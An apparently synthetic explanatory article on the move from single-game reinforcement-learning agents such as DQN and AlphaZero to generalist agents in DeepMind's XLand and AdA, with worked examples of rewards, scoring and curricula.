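# From single-game agents to generalist game agents: XLand, AdA, SIMA and their successors

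## What a single-game agent is, and five ways an agent can be more general

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it, such as moving a chess piece or pressing a joystick button. Researchers have written such programs for about seventy years, and for most of that time they built each one for a single game. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess, and AlphaGo, which the London laboratory DeepMind built and which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, played only Go.

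*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the history of these programs as a move from narrow towards somewhat more general intelligence. Early programs relied on hand-written knowledge of one game, while later ones learn their own features and generate their own training examples. This made the method more general, but each finished program still played only one game.

A single-game agent is a system built or trained to play one game, and its skill does not carry over to another game without new training. A generalist game agent is one trained system that plays many games, including some it did not train on. Since 2021, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and others have been trying to build generalist agents, starting with XLand, a simulated 3D space of computer-generated games.

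### How an agent learns one game

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Tic-tac-toe is enough to show how it works. The learner keeps a table of every position it might face, with a number beside each one: its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost and drawn positions get 0, and everything else starts at 0.5. On its turn the learner looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to and usually takes the one with the highest number. Now and then it picks another at random, because otherwise it would never find out that a move it rates poorly is actually good. After each ordinary move it shifts the estimate for the earlier position a little towards the estimate for the later one:

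V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Here α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1 and the learner wins on its next move from a position rated 0.5, that position's rating rises to 0.55. Over many games, higher ratings spread backwards from winning positions to the ones before them, and eventually to the opening move.

An episode is one game, from empty board to result. The reward is the 1 for a win. The policy is the rule that turns what the learner observes into a move. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In many games the player also earns points during play, and the learner then usually maximises a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is slightly below 1 so that early points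 count a little more than late ones.

The learner also needs an opponent, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. This is called self-play, and it means the opponent improves as fast as the learner does. A known weakness is that training can go in circles, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is succeeded by one that favours paper, then one that favours scissors, then rock again, as each version forgets how to beat older ones.

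A table of values works for tic-tac-toe, which has a few thousand positions. For chess, or for the image on a television screen, researchers instead use a neural network, which estimates the values of new positions from their similarity to positions it was trained on.

### Four strong agents and what bounded them

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a network the last four screen images of an Atari 2600 game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action, the network estimated the future score if the agent took that action now. The agent learned only from changes in the game score. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the work to 49 games, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that the agent, called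 DQN, played at more than 75% of a professional's level on more than half of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN learned to tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it.

The researchers used the same network design and training settings for every game, but they trained a new network from scratch for each one.

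AlphaZero did for board games roughly what DQN had done for Atari. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Given a position, the network puts out a vector **p** of move probabilities and a single number *v*, its estimate of the result. A search procedure then simulates 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly, and produces a better set of move probabilities, **π**. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the rules supply a result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

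(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. The first part pulls the network's forecast towards what actually happened, and the second pulls its instinctive choice of move towards what the search found. A better network makes for a better search, and the loop repeats. In chess AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version did not lose one of the 100 games it played against it.

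But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The three networks also have different input and output sizes, so the chess network cannot process a shogi position. It takes in an 8-by-8 board described in 119 layers and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the shogi network takes in a 9-by-9 board in 362 layers and chooses among 11,259.

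In StarCraft II, a war game played in real time, an agent may have up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and must take thousands of them before it learns whether it has won. Trial and error alone had almost no chance of working, so DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, which already made it better than 84% of active players. To keep the agent from cycling through strategies that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, the team then trained it in a league, where some agents played to beat everyone and others trained only to expose the main agents' flaws. AlphaStar ended up ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. Even within this one game, it needed a separate neural network for each of the three races players can choose, which have different units.

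OpenAI Five, the system that Berner and colleagues built for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Its developers then opened it to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games (in 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game). It handled 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. Developers who knew the game also designed the reward by hand, adding credit for things like collecting resources to the credit for winning. They wrote the reward at the start and changed it very little afterwards.

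Dota 2's publisher also kept releasing new versions of the game while OpenAI Five trained. Starting over each time would have cost too much, so the engineers developed a method they called surgery, which transferred the old network into one that fit the new version so that training could continue. They did this more than twenty times in ten months. The agent's skill could therefore survive a change of rules, but engineers had to transfer it.

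DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledged that AlphaZero could not learn another game without repeating RL from scratch, and that the same was true of the Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2 agents. The accompanying paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), added that such agents may cope with new maps and opponents, but that their goals stay the same between training and testing, and changing them can cause "catastrophic failure". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games to make them easier. Human players coped with the changes, but the RL agents' performance fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs. An agent that had learned a game as humans do should not get worse when the game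 gets simpler, and Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had been relying on shortcuts.

### Early attempts at one agent for many games

Research on general game-playing programs predates all of these systems. General Game Playing, a research programme from 2005, gave a program the formal rules of a game and asked it to reason its way to good moves. The General Video Game AI competition extended the idea to small arcade-style games and gave each program a model for simulating the consequences of its actions. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the reusable part in both was the solving procedure. This was also true of learning agents at first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) tested three standard deep RL algorithms on the competition's games, training each algorithm from scratch on every game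 for a million frames.

Two systems from 2022 each used one set of trained weights across many tasks. Gato was a single network that played Atari games, controlled robots and handled language. Multi-Game Decision Transformers trained a model on recorded play from 41 Atari games, treating play as a sequence to predict, much as a language model predicts text. It then tested the model on five games kept out of the original training, after further training on those five. The result therefore shows how well broad training helps an agent learn a new game, not how well the agent plays a new game without further training.

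### Five senses of "more general"

Calling an agent "general" tends to obscure that difference and others, because people use the word for at least five separate properties, each of which needs its own test.

The most familiar way an agent can be more general is to succeed on unseen tasks. Researchers keep some tasks out of training, and the agent attempts them zero-shot, without practicing them. What this tests depends on which tasks they held out. A new map usually keeps the same rules and controls. A new mode of the same game can change the rewards or the opponents, and Luo and colleagues point to Atari experiments from 2018 in which a new mode was enough to make a trained policy fail. A new game is a bigger step, but they warn that an agent may still succeed through common skills such as navigation, without understanding the unfamiliar rules.

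An agent that fails a new task at first may still learn it quickly. The less experience it needs to become competent, the more general it is in this sense. Agents also differ in how they learn. Some need further training, which changes the network's weights, while others keep their weights fixed and adapt using their memory of the last few minutes of play.

Accepting goals in ordinary language is a separate ability from playing many games. The policies of AlphaZero and DQN take only an observation as input. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal, which may be a formula or an English sentence, so someone can change the goal without retraining the agent. Google DeepMind's SIMA agents and the NitroGen model each play many different games with one set of weights. Luo and colleagues note that SIMA follows instructions, while NitroGen takes no language input.

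An agent can also be more general by staying on course for hours. By Berner and colleagues' count, a game of chess lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150, while a 45-minute game of Dota 2 takes roughly 20,000 actions. Commercial games that people play for days require far more, including remembering what one was doing the day before. The survey by Luo and colleagues describes a 2026 run in which four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model worked for about 27 hours, wrote 2,783 small programs, and killed the Ender Dragon, the final boss of Minecraft. However, this was a single run on the Easy setting, and the agents acted through a programming library instead of a keyboard and mouse.

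The last property, which is not a skill, is who or what chooses the goals. Designers may fix the goal in the reward, as they did for AlphaZero. A user may type it in, or another program may generate millions of goals during training. Or the system may have a persistent goal that it keeps pursuing across tasks and sessions without being asked. A system could excel at everything in the previous four paragraphs and still do nothing until someone gives it a task, which is close to the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a set of bounded services.

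### AlphaZero beside a human player

AlphaZero is a general learning algorithm, but the agents it produces are not general. If castling, a special move of king and rook, is no longer legal, a decent club player can keep playing, perhaps a little worse than usual, while AlphaZero has to be trained again. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) compared nine variants of chess, each with a small change to the rules, and AlphaZero learned its strategies for each variant from scratch. It could do so for any set of rules, without human games to copy, and no club player could match the result.

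Whether a game agent learns faster than a human depends on whether learning is measured in time or in games played. AlphaZero overtook the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours of training, which no human could do in a lifetime. But its full shogi training took 24 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play only about 180,000. Humans learn from far fewer games, partly because they start with relevant knowledge. Kumaran and Hassabis observe that a new Breakout player already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall.

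A club player who is asked to lose as fast as possible, or to let a child win without the child noticing, will try. AlphaZero's network has no input for such a request. AlphaZero also doesn't have to hold on to a plan for hours, since it searches afresh at every move and the position, with the few earlier moves it receives, contains nearly everything it needs. Finally, the club player chose to come to the club and can choose to go home, whereas AlphaZero doesn't decide whether to play.

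Even so, humans are not general in every sense. A chess master playing Go for the first time plays like a beginner. People are bad at succeeding immediately at truly unfamiliar games but good at learning them, so having one of these properties does not imply having the others.

The evidence that game agents are becoming more general may be strong for one of these five properties and weak for another. An agent that can play a game it has never seen may still lose track of what it is doing after an hour, and an agent that obeys any instruction may have no aims of its own. Many people nevertheless expect the five to arrive together, with bounded game players giving way to general agents that pursue arbitrary goals, because researchers want breadth and customers will pay for agents that do whatever they are told. The two questions are therefore in which of the five senses game AI is becoming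 more general, and what is driving the change.

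## XLand: training one agent on a whole space of games

The obvious way to build an agent that can handle unseen games is to train it on a great many games, but in 2021 there were too few. Atari offers a few dozen, each designed by hand. DeepMind considered this shortage one of the main reasons RL agents could not transfer their skills from one game to another, so it built XLand, which can generate billions of small multiplayer games and the worlds to play them in.

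Every XLand game has the same controls, physics and building blocks, but nearly everything else varies, including the player's goal.

### What makes up a task

Stooke and colleagues define a task as the combination of a world, a game and a set of co-players:

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

Here w is the world, g₁ to gₙ are the goals of the n players (three at most), and π₂ to πₙ are the policies that control every player except the agent in training. Changing any part makes a new task. Fetching a yellow sphere is easy if the other player stands still, and much harder if that player is also trying to get it.

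A world is the state of the simulation when play begins. It consists of a walled landscape of floors and ramps on up to six levels, a set of movable objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow), and the players' starting positions. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, after which it reappears where it started. A landscape of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, counting only those where the ramps connect properly and a player can reach at least half the area.

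The game consists of one goal for each player, written in a small formal language. The language has four relations: near, see, on and hold. "Near" means within one metre, for players 1.65 metres tall. "On" means touching a floor of a particular colour. Applying the relations to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and five floor colours gives 212 statements, which Stooke and colleagues call predicates. Each predicate, such as "I am holding the purple sphere", is either true or false at any moment. "And" joins predicates into an option, "or" joins options into a goal, and "not" can negate any predicate. With three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

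An XLand agent is a goal-conditioned policy whose network receives the goal as a small matrix of numbers, in which 1 marks a predicate that must be true and −1 marks one that must be false. DeepMind describes the goal as text, but the agent cannot process English.

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of real time. At each step the agent receives a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels from its own viewpoint, a few readings such as whether it is holding something, and its own goal. It does not see the other players' goals or its own reward. Only the training algorithm uses the reward, so during play the agent can tell whether it has succeeded only from what it observes.

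### From a goal to a reward

Stooke and colleagues give this goal as an example: hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. It has four predicates:

- φ₁: I am holding the purple sphere
- φ₂: I am near the yellow sphere
- φ₃: I see the opponent
- φ₄: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere

Each counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. An option is worth the lowest of its predicates, so it pays only if all of them are true, and the goal is worth the highest of its options, so one is enough:

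r = max( min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄) )

Suppose the agent starts beside the purple sphere, picks it up at once, and an invented episode then unfolds like this:

| Steps | What happens | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | φ₄ | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–199 | The agent carries the purple sphere towards the yellow one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 200–399 | It stands beside the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
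| 400–649 | The opponent appears and tags the purple sphere away | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 650–900 | The opponent picks up the yellow sphere and stays close | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before discounting, the agent scores 450 out of a possible 900. It earns reward for every step on which the goal is true, so finding the spheres quickly and then defending them both raise its score.

Many familiar games can be written in this language. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not see(opponent, me). In a simple version of Capture the Flag, each player wants a black cube on the floor of its own colour and not on the other's. In a form of rock-paper-scissors, a player is rewarded for holding a sphere of one colour unless the opponent is holding the colour that beats it.

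The same language can describe both cooperative and competitive games. Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a game is by listing every combination of true and false predicates in which at least one player earns reward, then calculating the share in which another player earns none. Suppose one player wants to hold the yellow sphere and the other wants to be near the yellow pyramid. Of the four combinations, one rewards neither player and is excluded, one rewards both, and two reward only one, so the competitiveness is 2/3. A game in which both players have the same goal has a competitiveness of 0, and hide and seek has 1. Randomly drawn goals almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the generator edits them until the game has the competitiveness the researchers requested.

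### Scoring an agent across incomparable games

In one XLand test task, the agent earns reward simply by staying where it starts, so a good player can collect nearly 900. In a game where two evenly matched players compete for one cube, a good score may be a small fraction of that. An average of raw scores would mostly reflect the easy games and hide complete failure on a few others, which a generalist agent is supposed to avoid.

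Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's score on each game by the best score that any known agent, or any random mixture of known agents, can guarantee on it. They use this as a stand-in for the true maximum, which nobody knows. They then sort the normalised scores from worst to best and take the percentiles from 0 (the agent's worst game) to 50 (its median game). They count one agent as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all these percentiles and higher at one or more.

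Five games and two agents, with invented numbers, are enough to show the effect:

| Game | Best known score | Agent A | Agent A, normalised | Agent B | Agent B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 1.0 | 240 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 600 | 600 | 1.0 | 180 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |

Agent A has the higher raw average, 280 against about 107. A still leads after normalising, with an average of 0.4 against B's 0.3. In sorted order, A's normalised scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and B's are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4. At the 0th, 25th and 50th percentiles, A scores 0 while B scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so B ranks higher. A's perfect scores lie above the median and don't count, so an agent cannot make up for failing at most games by doing very well at a few.

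The measure favours breadth, which suits the purpose. But a normalised score of 1 means that an agent matches the best agents in the reference group, not that it plays as well as possible or as well as a person. During training, the standard rises as better agents join the reference group. For the published results, the researchers kept the group fixed, so an agent can score above 1.

### How the agent trained

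Ordinary deep RL trains the network, as it did for DQN and AlphaZero, but the network has a special component for handling goals. One part processes the images and stores a memory of what has happened so far, without access to the goal. A second part, which Stooke and colleagues call the goal attention module, picks out what matters in that memory for the current goal. A goal can offer options, such as "A or B", and the module also estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the whole goal and from each option alone. A perfect player can expect at least as much reward from "A or B" as from A alone, because it can ignore B. The researchers built this into the network, so when the estimate for one option rises above the estimate for the whole goal, the network shifts to the internal state for pursuing that option.

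Early in training, though, a random XLand task teaches almost nothing. An agent that flails about will never stack the right cubes on the right floor, so it receives no reward to learn from. Late in training, many tasks are too easy to be useful. XLand deals with both problems through an automatic curriculum that the researchers call dynamic task generation. The generator proposes a task, and before training on it the agent plays ten trial episodes and a control policy, which chooses its actions at random, plays ten more. The task goes into training only if it passes three filters, which Stooke and colleagues illustrate with these thresholds:

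- the agent does not already do well, for example it scores above 450 in none of its ten episodes;
- the agent does better than chance, for example it beats the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten;
- the random policy does badly, for example it averages below 5.

What remains is a set of tasks that the agent has begun to learn and has not yet mastered.

The right thresholds may change as the agent improves, so the system adjusts them through population-based training. It trains a population of agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compares their normalised percentiles on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent is at least as good as another at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and clearly ahead overall, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger, including its thresholds, and then randomly changes some of the copied settings.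 This favours curricula that produce broad ability, without anyone having to identify them in advance.

Finally, the whole process ran for five generations, each starting with fresh networks. For their first 4 billion steps, the new networks received an extra penalty for acting differently from the previous generation's best agent, a technique called distillation. After that, they trained on reward alone. Each generation's best agent also became an opponent for later generations, so the co-players grew stronger as well.

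The first two generations of agents earned a point whenever their goal changed from false to true or from true to false, rather than for every step on which it was true. Agents cannot see their reward, so the ordinary rule can discourage them from touching anything in case they are already succeeding. The altered rule encouraged them to change things. By the end of the second generation, the agents scored at least something on 91% of the test tasks, but their 10th-percentile score was only 23%. From the third generation on, the researchers returned to the ordinary reward, and the agents learned to do the tasks well.

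To see which parts mattered, the researchers trained agents without them and compared 10th-percentile scores. Removing population-based training lowered the score by about 20%. Replacing the goal attention module with a simpler network as well lowered it by about another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation while keeping the rest lowered it by about 65%. In separate runs that started from scratch, agents without either the curriculum or the altered reward learned nothing useful. The choice of training tasks therefore mattered more than the network's design, as one would expect if a lack of suitable tasks had been holding such agents back.

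From the third generation onwards, the curriculum moved towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options to choose from, although it was not explicitly designed to favour any particular kind of game.

### What the agents could do

Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks, and took 200 billion steps. At the training speed of about 50,000 steps per second, this would take around 46 days. At human playing speed, it would take roughly 850 years.

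The main test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 world-game pairs with seven different co-players. The researchers kept all of these worlds and games out of training, along with any game that differed from a test game only in its object colours.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. Its 10th-percentile score was 82% and its median 112%. Stooke and colleagues found that nearly all the tasks on which it earned nothing required it to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor, which they judged impossible even for a human. In another, a bug had placed the target object out of reach. Excluding these tasks, the agent earned some reward on every test task.

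But "scored" here means that the goal was true for at least one step out of 900. The 10th-percentile figure is a better sign of ability, since the agent reached at least 82% of what the reference agents could achieve on nine games in ten. The reference agents were earlier products of the same project, some trained on simplified parts of XLand, so a median of 112% does not show how the agent compares with a person.

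The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including Capture the Flag, hide and seek and King of the Hill, and kept them out of training. On Capture the Flag, the fourth-generation agent could take the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way home, while the fifth usually found its way back. In another task, the agent had to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and let it fall, earning a little reward each time it was in the air. The fifth threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often wedging it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

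The final agent earned reward on 36 of the 42 hand-authored tasks. Three of the six failures required it to lead or herd another player somewhere. In one of these, the other player's policy was to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor, but it never did. Stooke and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent scores in every evaluation task that a human can solve, which is true of the computer-generated test set but not of the hand-authored tasks. The failures also suggest that excluding some generated tasks as "impossible" was a little generous to the agent, because most of those tasks also required getting another player to do something. The "impossible" label is probably right where the other player has no reason to cooperate, but the exclusions removed the kind of task at which the agent was weakest.

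In 500 simple test tasks, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one that started afresh with the new goal, partly because the part of its network that remembers the world doesn't depend on the goal.

Some skills also improved without direct practice. The researchers saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent at intervals during its training and had them all play hide and seek against one another in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although hide and seek was not among the training games. They probably improved because many training games contain parts of it, such as a goal of seeing the other player while that player is busy with something else. In a version of the game of Chicken, where each player can yield or try to dominate, later copies yielded more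 when playing against themselves but dominated much weaker copies. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may only require a competent enough partner.

A separate experiment measured how fast the agent could learn a new task. The researchers trained it on each of a selection of the hand-written tasks for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes of computing, without the curriculum or the population. They compared the results with the agent's performance before the extra training and with new agents trained for the same 100 million steps. As a percentage of 900, an upper limit that no agent can actually reach, the new agents averaged 9%, while the XLand agent averaged 39% before the extra training and 77% after it. Most of the new agents earned nothing. With the extra training, the XLand agent even learned to lead the follower to the right floor.

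Broad training gave the XLand agent a clear advantage, though partly because it had already taken 2,000 times as many steps as the agent that started from scratch. The 30 minutes also reflects the speed of the computers, since 100 million steps at human speed would take about five months of continuous play. The XLand agent had to change its weights to learn, whereas the successor project, XLand 2.0, trained an agent to pick up a new task during play.

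### Experimentation, tool use or luck

The episodes that attracted the most interest were those in which the agent seemed to be trying things out. In one, it had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, and there was no ramp. The agent had never been in this situation because the training worlds were always connected. It walked around the block and began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed leaning against the upper floor. The agent used its freeze gadget to hold the slab in place, then walked up it to the pyramid.

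In another episode the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple cube was near both the black and yellow cubes, but the black and yellow cubes were not near each other. It repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them. At around 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement, looked again, and stopped.

Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations of the object-throwing: the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or it may have learned that moving objects around is a good idea when nothing else works. They interpret the cube episode in the second way, as a general fallback in which the agent, unable to solve a task at once, plays with the objects and checks by eye whether it has succeeded. As some evidence for the checking, they report that the network's activity can be used to tell whether the agent's goal is currently met with at least 80% accuracy,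 even though the agent never receives its reward as an input. DeepMind adds that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently.

The same episodes could have a simpler explanation. An agent that moves objects at random and stops when the predicates in its goal are true would behave much like the one in the video. Training could have produced both behaviours. The first two generations earned points for making goals true and then false again, and distillation passed their habits on to the third. Training also included an extra task in which the network had to predict whether each predicate in its goal was true, with the simulator supplying the right answers. The cube puzzle is also easier than it looks, because three cubes in a rough line have only three possible middle cubes, so a random line solves it one time in three.

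If the agent were experimenting rather than just shuffling objects, it would learn from its failures, for example by not repeating an arrangement that had already failed. Stooke and colleagues report no test of this. The failed tasks offer some indirect evidence, which mostly suggests shuffling. An agent with a general habit of experimenting might have tried walking in different directions to see what the follower did, but the XLand agent did not. In the rock-paper-scissors game against an opponent that always holds yellow, the winning choice is to pick up the purple sphere. The fifth-generation agent stole the opponent's yellow sphere instead, which also works, but neither it nor its predecessor sought out the purple one. DeepMind published clips of agents reaching the pyramid in several different ways, but on a hand-written task with much the same description, in which the agent must use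 objects to reach a higher floor, it never earned any reward.

The XLand agent can do something useful in a situation it has never met and can tell when it has succeeded, neither of which the Atari agents managed. The evidence does not show that it forms and tests ideas about how the world works.

### How general "generally capable" is

The paper's title describes the agents as "generally capable". Whether that is fair depends on how much the test tasks resembled the training tasks. Both used the same controls, gravity, gadgets and objects, and their goals came from the same 212 predicates. A held-out game was therefore a new combination of parts that the agent had probably met many times.

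This is still a demanding test. The 700,000 games an agent trained on are a tiny fraction of the 10³⁷ available, so it could not have succeeded by memorising them. It must have learned what "near", "not" and "or" require it to do, in a form it can reuse. Single-game agents had no comparable ability, and Stooke and colleagues were right to treat this as a step beyond them.

But the language can't express every goal. Each goal is a condition on the present moment, so the language can't specify an order, such as touching the blue floor before the red one. It also can't specify anything outside the list of predicates, such as building the tallest possible tower. The agent's input has no way to represent such goals, just as AlphaZero's has no way to represent a request to lose. XLand still greatly expanded the range of goals an agent can be given, from one fixed objective to an enormous family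 of them.

Some of the hand-written XLand tasks tested the agent near the edge of its training experience. In one, the agent had to cross a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. No training world contained a place from which a player could not escape, and Stooke and colleagues conclude that their agents assume they cannot get trapped. The agent also failed tasks that required it to make several ramps. A simple explanation for both failures is that the agent generalised along the dimensions that varied in training (layouts, goals and opponents) but not along those that stayed fixed. If so, varying more dimensions should produce a more general agent, and there is no obvious reason for the method to stop working. But good results inside XLand would then be weak evidence about performance in any other environment, and Stooke and colleagues tested the agents only in XLand.

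In *Proposal*, outside commentators Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner described the agents as behaving "somewhat competently" in XLand, and suggested experiments to measure how an RL agent's ability to generalise depends on the complexity of the problem. They pointed out that researchers who scale up language models can mostly ignore the problem's complexity, because it stays the same while the model and the data grow, whereas RL researchers can also make the problem harder. The 2021 results don't show how much more training an agent would need if XLand had ten times as many relations, or goals that unfold over an hour.

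## AdA: learning the rules of a new task within minutes

The XLand agents of 2021 often succeeded at an unfamiliar game straight away, but when one failed, engineers had to change its weights through more training. This is a limitation because some games can't be won reliably on the first try, however skilled the player. XLand 2.0, the next version of DeepMind's simulated world, includes a game with three spheres, where picking up one particular sphere produces the object the player needs. Each attempt lasts ten seconds, only long enough to reach one sphere, so a newcomer has to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

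The right sphere stays the same from one attempt to the next. A player who remembers the results can rule out the wrong spheres, so the best possible chance of success is 1/3 on the first attempt, 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 on the second, and 1 on the third. A player with no memory stays at 1/3. The initial 1/3 is zero-shot success, and the rise to 1 is adaptation.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) presented AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, which was built to improve over repeated attempts at a new task. They measured its zero-shot ability by its score on a held-out task with a single attempt, and its adaptation by how much that score improved with more attempts. Its weights stayed fixed throughout the test.

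### How an agent can learn without changing its weights

Bauer and colleagues call one attempt at a task a trial. It lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which everything in the world returns to its starting position. For AdA, an episode is a run of trials at the same task, with one to six trials per episode during training. AdA's memory carries over between trials and clears only when the episode ends.

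At every step AdA receives the image from its own viewpoint, its goal, its last action, the reward it has just earned, and the time and number of trials left. The 2021 agents never saw their reward, whereas AdA can use it to tell which attempts worked. Its policy is

aₜ ~ π_θ( · | hₜ )

where aₜ is the next action, θ stands for the network's weights, and hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed, done and earned since its first trial at this task. Training adjusts θ to maximise the expected discounted reward over the whole episode, averaged over a very large number of tasks. Because later trials count too, a network that ignores what happened in the first trial earns less than one that uses it. During a test θ doesn't change, but hₜ grows, so the same network can behave differently in the third trial than in the first.

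This is meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. Training changes the weights over weeks and produces a network that learns within seconds by filling its memory. The tic-tac-toe learner updated a table of values using a rule that a programmer had chosen, whereas AdA has to acquire its fast learning rule through training.

It emerges only if the training tasks differ in ways that the agent can't know in advance. If the left-hand sphere were the correct one in every training task, the weights would store "go left", and the agent would never learn to find out which sphere is correct.

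### Hidden rules

The original XLand varied its landscapes, goals and opponents, but its physics never changed, so agents had little to discover about how the world worked. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which change how the world works from task to task. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the listed objects appear. For example, when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear in their place.

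The game can hide all or part of a rule from the player. If it hides a whole rule, the player knows only that the rule exists. It can also hide one object wherever it occurs, or the relation between two objects, in which case the player knows which two matter but not whether they must touch, be near each other or do something else.

To make a single-player task, the generator picks a goal and works backwards, adding a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects and dead-end rules that use up objects the player may need, so a player who bumps everything together will often make the task unsolvable until the next trial. The goals are simpler than in 2021. Each is a single relation or its negation, with no "and" or "or". But a chain of rules can force the player to do things in sequence, which the old goal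 language couldn't. Bauer and colleagues estimate that there are at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

One of their hand-written test tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, asks the player to hold a black cube when the world contains none. There are two hidden rules. One creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. Suppose that a yellow sphere near a purple pyramid makes the cube, that a yellow sphere near a black pyramid makes both vanish, and that a trial lasts 30 seconds. AdA takes 7.5 steps per second and earns 1 for each step on which it holds the cube. With invented timings, three trials might go like this:

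| Trial | What the agent does | What its memory now contains | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries the sphere to the black pyramid, and both vanish | This pair leads nowhere | 0 |
| 2 | Carries the sphere to the purple pyramid, and holds the new cube from 18 seconds on | This pair makes the cube | 90 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the purple pyramid, and holds the cube from 8 seconds on | A faster route | 165 |

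Bauer and colleagues report this pattern on many of their test tasks. In the first trial or two, AdA tries combinations and finds either the solution or a dead end. Afterwards it collects the right objects more directly. With eight trials at Wrong Pair Disappears, its final score comes close to that of a copy that had extra training on the test tasks.

Bauer and colleagues call AdA's early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". AdA does use the results of its attempts, because its score rises with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out computer-generated tasks. There was no such evidence for the 2021 agent, which might only have been shuffling objects until something worked. But AdA's average score on the first trial is the same whether it has one trial or eight. A player who was deliberately experimenting might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to learn something useful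 for the other seven, and AdA does not. Bauer and colleagues note that this could be the best policy for XLand 2.0. It could also be a side effect of training, which rewarded every trial and discounted later rewards, and so may have discouraged AdA from giving up early reward.

### What the training needed

Bauer and colleagues attribute AdA's adaptation to a vast and varied set of tasks, a large attention-based memory and an automatic curriculum. They tested each by training agents with and without it.

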